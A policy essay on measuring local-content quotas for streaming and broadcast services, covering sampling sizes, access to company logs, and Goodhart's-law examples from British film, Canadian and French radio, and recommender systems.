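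### How many users make a sample

The French study measured the page that a new customer sees. To find out what existing customers see, a regulator has to sample them, and it will need a larger sample than it might expect.

Suppose the true local share of impressions is about 10%, and the regulator wants an estimate that is within one percentage point 95% of the time. If every impression were independent of the others, it would need

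1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.01² ≈ 3,460 impressions

But impressions from the same user are not independent. Someone who likes Québec films sees many of them, and someone else sees hardly any. Statisticians describe this with a within-user correlation, which is 0 if one user's impressions are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each user sees either only local works or none. With a correlation of 0.2 and 50 impressions per user, the sample must grow by a factor of

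1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

The regulator then needs about 37,300 impressions from some 750 users. Recording more impressions per user hardly reduces the number of users needed, which is still about 700 at 500 impressions each.

This is why a few test accounts cannot stand in for a sample. Even if ten accounts behaved exactly like ten randomly chosen customers, their average could easily be eight points too high or too low, however long they ran. Accounts without a history tend to get similar screens because the recommender has no data to distinguish them. Repeating the test therefore gives a stable number, but it describes only new customers. In the YouTube audit by Escher and colleagues, for example, blank accounts alone would not have revealed the drop in Kyrgyz recommendations after a child watches cartoons.

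The number of accounts needed to check a service depends on the service. The CSA, French-speaking Belgium's media regulator, compared two accounts on five local services for *Qu'est-ce qu'on regarde* (2025). On Sooner, a film service, editors seemed to choose everything, so one account would be enough. On Proximus, the two accounts had different banners and rows, and different films within the rows.

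Test accounts are better for finding out what the software responds to. A researcher can give two accounts the same history except for a few French cartoons, then compare their recommendations. A large difference can justify a closer look at the company's logs.

The regulator needs much larger samples for small language groups. To estimate a 1% share to within 0.1 percentage points, with the same correlation, it would need about 8,200 users. It must also decide in advance how to treat a borderline result, such as an estimate of 9.4%, plus or minus one percentage point, when the rule requires 10%.

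### Logs and volunteers

A sample of that size is easy to draw from a company's logs. The regulator picks the users at random after the month has ended, and the company supplies their records. To calculate the average share, the regulator needs only the number of impressions each user received and how many of those were of local works. It should separately check the labels that mark works as local, because labelling errors can distort the result even in a perfect sample.

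That arrangement would suit the CRTC, whose power to demand data excludes anything that "could identify any individual audience member", as the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026) explains. Two totals reveal far less than a full viewing record, which might identify someone even with names removed, since a month of one person's choices can be distinctive.

Donated data does not depend on the company's honesty. Volunteers can install software that records what a service shows them, or pass on records they have requested from the company. But people who volunteer for a study of local culture probably like it more than most. Suppose one user in ten is a fan whose impressions are 28% local, and everyone else's are 8% local. The true average is 10%. If fans are four times as likely to volunteer, the average among volunteers will be about 14%, and recruiting more of them in the same way will not correct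 the error.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives independent researchers in Europe another way to get data, at least in principle. Once approved, they can ask a national authority to obtain data from very large online platforms for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The platform can ask the authority to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Article 40 probably does not cover Netflix, and a study of a language's decline might not qualify as research on systemic risks.

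Without such access, researchers mostly use what companies choose to publish. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found that 98 of 171 recent papers testing news recommenders used the same Microsoft dataset. This dataset is useful for this purpose because it records the articles people saw but did not click, which two of the other three common datasets leave out. But van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that no single dataset can be enough, because the data needed varies between regions and over time. They want European law to secure lasting access.

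### What should stay confidential

The companies want to limit how much data they hand over and who sees it. DIMA told the CRTC to collect data only where necessary for a clear objective, and to keep sensitive financial and operational information strictly confidential. This is partly reasonable, because a rival could learn from detailed impression logs which songs a service is promoting and to whom.

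However, producers cannot challenge a figure if they do not know how the company calculated it. DIMA itself made a similar argument when the CRTC admitted APEM's three studies on the last day of its 2025 hearing, objecting that the other parties had not had a fair chance to respond to 226 pages of new evidence. Producers could make the same objection to a company's confidential compliance report. In France, industry representatives have asked for an exception to business secrecy for data on production obligations, which would require changing national rules.

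The regulator could resolve most of the conflict by examining the logs in confidence and publishing only the local share, the margin of error, the definitions and the method. Competitors could not learn how the ranking works from this information.

Publishing definitions is especially important while each company chooses its own. Suppose two services have identical screens that load 1,000 images, 100 of them local, but only 60 become visible as the user scrolls, three of them local. A company that counts loaded images reports a local share of 10%, and one that counts visible images reports 5%. Before comparing services, the CRTC would have to make them count the same thing or recalculate the figures from their logs.

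### When the service knows it is being measured

A system may behave differently when someone is measuring it. A service could recognize test accounts by their empty histories or regular visits and show them more local works. It could also show everyone more local works during a reporting period that it knows in advance. French-speaking Belgium, for example, has required services to report the views of each work for a one-month reference period. A team that knows the count is in March may schedule its promotion of Belgian films for that month without intending to deceive anyone.

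Random dates and unannounced accounts make cheating harder, but the main safeguard is data that the company does not control. A small panel of volunteers can provide this data by recording what appears on their screens. The volunteers can be a poor sample of the public because the regulator uses their recordings to check the company's logs, not to estimate the share of local content. The regulator compares what each volunteer's screen showed with what the company logged for that person at that moment. If the logs were wrong for 2% of screens, a check of 200 randomly chosen screens would have a 98% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The company must not know who the volunteers are until it has handed over the logs.

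## How rules are met on paper and missed in purpose

Quotas for local works are much older than streaming, and companies have met several of them while doing little for the culture they were meant to support. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from its goal: adversarial, causal, extremal and regressional. The history of quotas has examples of each.

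### Films made to be counted

In 1926, British films made up less than 5% of those shown in British cinemas. A year later Parliament passed a law that required distributors to acquire, and cinemas to show, a minimum share of British films. Both shares rose in stages to 20%. The law measured the shares in feet of film and did not test quality.

The aim was partly cultural. Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, told the House of Commons in 1937 that a man's foreign boots "cannot give him an idea", but foreign films could (Hansard, *Cinematograph Films Bill*).

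American companies needed British footage to keep distributing their own films, so they paid for the cheapest films that would qualify. Screening the Past's *Quota Quickies*, a review of Steve Chibnall's history of these films, describes six-day shoots on budgets of about a pound a foot. Some cinemas apologized for the films in their own advertisements. An official committee under Lord Moyne found that most of the quickies were worthless and lay largely unsold in the renters' offices, the clearest sign that the rule had failed.

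This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which someone with a different goal learns how a measure works and meets it without serving its purpose. Stanley said some renters had done this deliberately and regarded the cost as a tax.

Historians disagree about how bad the result was. The review calls the policy a disaster that did British film more harm than good, although it gave early work to the director Michael Powell and the actor Errol Flynn. BFI's *10 great quota quickies* argues that the films "helped save British cinema". Lawrence Napper, in *A Despicable Tradition* (2002), defends them partly because they preserved music-hall and variety acts that nobody would otherwise have filmed. If the goal was to put British life on the screen, a cheap film of a music-hall comedian may have served it better than an expensive film made to sell in America.

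The figures are also partly to the law's credit. By 1936, British films had 29.45% of screenings, well above the required 20%. A speaker in the House of Lords thought cinemas had exceeded their quota every year (Hansard, 1938). The difference between the two quotas probably explains much of this. A renter only had to acquire British footage, but a cinema had to show it to a paying audience, so it had a reason to look for the better films.

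### A second measure, and how to fake it

Stanley's bill tried to fix this by setting a minimum cost. A film would count towards the renters' quota only if its labour costs came to at least £1 a foot and £7,500 in total. Labour was about half the cost of a film, so the cheapest qualifying film would cost about £15,000, compared with £6,000 for a 6,000-foot quickie made at a pound a foot. Stanley reasoned that a renter who spent that much would try to earn it back, and so would have to make a film people wanted to see.

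Moyne's committee had preferred that a panel watch and judge each film. Stanley objected that producers could not plan if they learned only afterwards whether a film counted. The bill kept a version of the panel as a second way for cheaper films of special entertainment value to qualify.

Before the cost test became law, Members of Parliament worked out how producers could defeat it. A producer could pay an inflated salary to a relative, or to a technician who quietly returned most of it. The film's recorded labour costs could then exceed £7,500 even if it sold at a profit for £5,000 or £6,000. According to Hansard (1938), the government added a clause that let officials disregard any payment too large to be genuine. One member asked whether officials would examine the books of every film or only one in five or ten, and the reply gave no figure.

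The bill also gave double credit to films with labour costs of £3 a foot. That is £1.50 per foot of credit, compared with £1 for the cheapest qualifying film, so nobody would spend more just to earn the credit. But a renter that wanted an expensive British film anyway now needed half as many British films.

Even an honest response to the cost test had a drawback. The government lowered the renters' quota because it expected the quickies to disappear and leave cinemas short of films. In a February 1938 debate recorded in Hansard, an opponent of the cut said that 60 studio stages already stood idle and thousands of people were out of work.

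### Songs at dawn and titles nobody opens

Canada's radio quota was 30% Canadian songs a week, spread in a "reasonable" way over each day, until the CRTC (1998) raised it to 35% in the late 1990s. The Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* (1986) later required commercial stations to reach 35% both over the whole week and between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays.

The proxy is the number of songs broadcast, whether or not anyone is listening. The CRTC's *Music Use Study* (2005) counted songs hour by hour after the weekday rule had come in, which makes it possible to compare protected hours with unprotected ones. Adding up its hourly counts gives these shares:

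| | Monday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian songs in Toronto, 6 to 9 a.m. | 33% | 61% |
| Canadian songs in Toronto, 9 a.m. to midnight | 38% | 30% |
| French songs on Montréal's French stations, 4 to 6 p.m. | 54% | 6% |
| French songs on Montréal's French stations, 8 p.m. to midnight | 97% | 94% |

On Monday, Toronto's stations spread Canadian songs fairly evenly. On Saturday, which had no daytime minimum, the stations put these songs in the early morning, when many people are asleep. Montréal's stations had a separate quota for songs in French, also with a weekday daytime minimum. They played almost only French songs late in the evening, and no French songs between 5 and 6 p.m. on Saturday. This pattern comes from counts on single days, which don't establish why the stations scheduled songs this way.

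In the causal form of Goodhart's law, a measure and a goal used to rise together, but raising the measure doesn't bring about the goal. Playing a song on the radio usually meant that people heard it, because stations played songs when people were listening. A station that broadcasts a song at dawn raises its count of plays but reaches few listeners.

Weighting each song by its audience shows the size of the gap. Toronto's stations played 34.9% Canadian songs that Saturday. If the audience before 9 a.m. was a fifth of the audience later in the day (an invented figure), Canadian songs made up only 30.8% of what people heard:

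(180 × 0.2 + 419) / (297 × 0.2 + 1,417) = 30.8%

The weekday rule worked within its hours but left stations free to use evenings and weekends. Stations also found a gap in the Government of Canada's regulations, which count a "montage", a compilation of excerpts from several songs, as one musical selection. Suppose a station plays 35 Canadian songs and 65 other selections, ten of which are montages of six foreign hits each. It reports 35% Canadian music, but only 35 of the 150 songs its listeners hear, or 23%, are Canadian. The CRTC's *Revised Commercial Radio Policy* (2022) aimed to stop stations from evading the quotas this way.

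Europe's catalogue quota is open to the same causal failure. A title's presence in a catalogue used to be a fair sign that somebody wanted to watch it, because services bought what they expected people to play. A service that buys European titles just to reach the 30% quota need not expect anyone to watch them, and AI-generated films could make this filler even cheaper.

The evidence that services have done this on a large scale is much weaker than the evidence about British quickies. The headline share counts a forgotten comedy from 1974 the same as a new drama, so it cannot reveal the practice. Age alone would not prove it either, since an old film may be a classic. A better sign would be a group of titles that a service bought shortly before an official count and showed to hardly anyone. The regulator could respond by counting only recent works, as Australia's spending rule does, but services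 would then have less reason to keep classics.

### Filling 40% with a few hits

Since 1996, French law has required that 40% of the songs on private popular music radio stations be in French. At least half of those must come from new talent or be new releases. The proxy is again the number of plays, which a station can raise by repeating a song as well as by adding a different one. Some stations relied heavily on a few French hits, and recent ones counted toward both requirements.

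This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which pressure to raise a measure takes it beyond the range where it tracked the goal. When a station plays French songs only because its listeners like them, more French plays usually mean a wider variety of French songs. But a station that has to reach 40% in a style with few French hits may just repeat the same songs.

Broadcasters blame the quota. French stations complained that they had too few suitable songs. Canadian stations told their regulator in the 1990s that they sometimes kept Canadian songs on their playlists longer to meet the quota. Their trade association, CAB (2025), still says that the rules force stations to overplay the Canadian songs that listeners like. The complaint is plausible, but it doesn't show that stations lacked other suitable songs, because a hit is the safest choice even for a station with plenty of alternatives.

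France changed the rule in 2016. If a station's ten most-played French titles take more than half of its French plays, the plays beyond that half no longer count towards the quota. Take a station that plays 1,000 songs, 400 of them in French, with 300 of those plays going to the top ten:

- Plays that the top ten may contribute: 400 / 2 = 200
- Other French plays: 100
- French share that counts: (200 + 100) / 1,000 = 30%

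The station used to comply and now misses the quota by ten points.

Under the cap, a station can still meet the quota by repeating 20 songs instead of ten. If 20 French songs get 20 plays each, the top ten have exactly half of the 400 plays, so every play counts toward the quota. The cap also applies to each station separately, so every station in the country could play the same 20 songs. And it would be a bad rule for a small language. If only 12 songs exist in that language, the top ten will have 83% of the plays even if a station plays them all equally.

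### Works that qualify on a technicality

A quota law has to define a local work, and any definition lets in some works that do little for the cultural goal. In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing whatever scores well also selects for the error. Even when a quota's definition is close to the goal, the works companies buy to meet the quota can fall far short of it.

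Suppose 1,000 programmes count as Australian under a network's quota, and 100 of them come from New Zealand. A network that chose at random would fill about a tenth of its quota with New Zealand programmes. But those programmes may already have earned back their costs at home, so their owners can sell them cheaply. A network that buys the 100 cheapest programmes could end up buying only New Zealand ones.

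Broadcasters can fill Australia's quota for local programmes with programmes from New Zealand. A group of New Zealand producers challenged the broadcasting regulator's content standard, and in *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998) the High Court of Australia ruled the standard unlawful because the regulator had to respect Australia's trade agreements, one of which promised New Zealand equal treatment. The regulator then rewrote the standard so that New Zealand programmes counted too. It could not close the loophole by itself, because the quota conflicted with an act of Parliament. The extent of the problem can be measured by the share of "Australian" hours that New Zealand programmes fill, which the total doesn't show.

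British film law had a similar problem 60 years earlier. Films from anywhere in the Empire could count as British, and New South Wales and Victoria then passed film quotas of their own. A Board of Trade official warned the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films (1936), chaired by Moyne, that renters would start making films in Australia to satisfy both quotas at once. Ministers later proposed an amendment, recorded in Hansard (1938), under which a film would count towards the renters' quota only if its maker and studio were in the United Kingdom and enough of the labour costs went to people there. That protected British studios, but it removed a reason for renters to buy films from the rest of the Empire.

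British works still count as European under the EU directive after Brexit. The directive includes works from countries that belong to the European Convention on Transfrontier Television, a Council of Europe treaty, and Britain remains a party to it. A service can therefore meet part of the 30% share with English-language series that it would have bought anyway. If a third of the titles in that 30% were British, only 20% of the catalogue would come from the rest of Europe.

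Whether this defeats the directive's purpose is debatable. Britain is still a European country, and its programmes are an alternative to American ones, but they don't help producers inside the EU or viewers who want works in Slovenian. A member state can deal with the language problem by also requiring a share of works in its own language, as France has done. If the EU excluded British works, British producers would have a reason to qualify through co-productions with Irish or French partners.

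### Fans and labels can push songs too

People outside a streaming service can also influence a measure. A recommender learns from playlists that users make, so people who want to promote a song can change the data instead of the ranking. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested how well this works. They took a model that the music service Deezer had used for all its customers and trained it on a million playlists by Spotify users in the United States. The model reads the start of a playlist and recommends songs to follow.

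In the experiment, each fan adds one new song to one existing playlist. Small groups do best by placing it directly after the least popular song on that playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear on only one playlist, so the model has little other data on what should follow them, and a single addition can be enough to get the new song recommended.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success by amplification. This is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans changed:

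| Playlists changed, out of about a million | Song in a random position | Song after the least popular track |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 2,000 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

When fans add their song to 200 playlists, they change 0.02% of the data, and the model recommends the song for 0.46% of other playlists, or about one in 220. This is an amplification of 22.8. Without coordination, the same 200 additions have no effect. Even with 60 playlists, the amplification can be up to 25, and the method can produce 40 times as many recommendations as an average song gets from the same number of playlists.

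To use this strategy, fans need to know which songs are unpopular, and public stream counts are a good enough guide. A group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the full effect by using these counts, even though the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017.

This looks like a low-effort way for new local artists to get past popularity bias. It did little damage in the tests, where the new recommendations replaced songs at all levels of popularity and no single artist lost much. But the method works just as well for a star, or for a record label that controls hundreds of playlists. Nobody has shown that it works on a live service, which could filter out suspicious changes or mix in other signals.

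Suppose a service follows a local-content rule by adjusting its ranking so that French songs get exactly 10% of the exposure. If a label's campaign wins one of those songs an extra percentage point, the service will have to promote other French songs less. Most of the loss will then fall on other French artists, whereas without the rule it would be spread over the whole catalogue. To counter such campaigns, the service could discount songs that suddenly appear on many playlists, but it would then also penalize a new singer whose fans are simply enthusiastic.

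### Cheating and cheap compliance

In the 1930s, The Cine Technician, a journal for film workers, warned that renters would again find a way to achieve "obedience to the letter and neglect of the spirit". The warning was about deliberate evasion, but ranking software can produce the same result without anyone intending it.

Suppose a service has to give local works another 10 million impressions a month, and its software looks for the way that loses the fewest plays:

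| Where the impressions could go | Available | Plays lost per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom rows of the page | 6 million | 0.5 |
| Users who already like local works | 4 million | 1 |
| Top rows, for everyone else | 40 million | 8 |

The software puts local works in the bottom rows and on the fans' pages, which produces exactly 10 million impressions and loses 7,000 plays. Using the top rows for everyone else would lose 80,000. Because the rule counted all impressions equally, the software chose the ones that lost the fewest plays. This hid local works from people who don't already know them, though no engineer decided to do so.

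The remedy depends on whether the activity being counted is genuine. The British clause against inflated salaries let officials disregard payments that were not genuine, and a similar clause could deal with a service that buys fake plays. It would not help here because every impression is real, so the regulator has to change what it counts. It makes sense to reserve penalties for concealment and sham transactions, and to treat other cases as a fault in the rule.

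If recommendation software meets a rule by showing local works at the bottom of the page, the company can at first say it didn't intend this. Once its managers have seen the pattern in the company's own reports, they are choosing to keep local works there if they leave the software unchanged.

### Repairs, and what they open up

A regulator can make it harder to comply on paper only by pairing measures, so that the easiest way to raise one lowers another. The CRTC takes a step toward this by asking services to measure both what they do and the effect it has. In the example above, a minimum number of plays per thousand impressions of local works would discourage services from putting those works in the bottom rows, where hardly anyone plays them. But it would also give services more reason to recommend local works to existing fans, who play them most often. The regulator would therefore also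 need to count how many users see a minimum amount of local work. A service could meet that requirement by showing everyone the same well-known film, so the regulator would still need a cap on concentration.

Each extra measure blocks one way of meeting the rule without serving its purpose, but it also raises the cost of reporting and makes it more likely that an honest specialist service will fail at least one test. Three measures that cover different harms are probably better than ten that overlap.

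If a quota counts content by audience, songs played at dawn and films listed at the bottom of the page add little towards it. In a rough version of this for Canadian television, the CRTC (2004) gave broadcasters a time credit of 125% to 150% for Canadian dramas shown in the peak evening hours. The credit rewarded better slots, but it also reduced the total hours of Canadian programmes a station had to show. With a credit of 150%, 20 hours of peak drama counted as 30, so the station could drop ten hours of other Canadian programmes.

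A regulator can avoid that by weighting every programme, local or foreign, by its audience and keeping the required share the same. One play to half a million people would still count as much as 50 plays to 10,000, so a radio station could meet most of its quota with a few hits at breakfast and ignore new artists. A streaming service could similarly autoplay a local song for everyone and count them all as listeners. Audience weights therefore work best with a cap on concentration and a rule that excludes plays people quickly abandon.

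Another approach is to set how much a company must spend and let it choose how many works to spend it on. A proposal in the evidence to the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films would have required renters to spend £2 for each foot of film they owed under the quota. A renter who owed 20,000 feet could have bought all of it at £2 a foot, or 10,000 feet at £4. Making cheaper films would no longer have saved the renter money. The weak point would have been the accounts, as it was with the cost test.

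All of these repairs need revision, because companies learn to get around them. British film bodies asked for a cost test in 1929, two years after the original act, and again in 1931. But the act had fixed its quotas for ten years with no way to change them, and the cost test did not arrive until 1938. The new law let the Board of Trade vary the cost minimum by order, and an amendment recorded in Hansard removed a limit of one quarter on how far the Board could vary it. The CRTC plans to review its framework sooner, after three years of reporting, but ranking software may change many times in that period.

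A fixed revision date also gives the rule's opponents time to prepare. Street (1985), in *Financial and Political Aspects of State Intervention in the British Film Industry*, names the film trade's campaigns and relations with the United States among the main influences on the 1938 act. Canada's recent trade talks suggest that both kinds of pressure persist. One answer is to set the goal in the statute and regularly review only the measures and the numbers.

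Companies can also hold back before each review, just as they can before the first baseline is measured. If the regulator sets each new target at the level a service has just reached, a service that could give local works 14% of its exposure has good reason to stop at the required 10%. The regulator can remove much of that incentive by basing the new target on something the service does not control, such as the results of similar services. It then has to make sure those services do not agree to hold back together.
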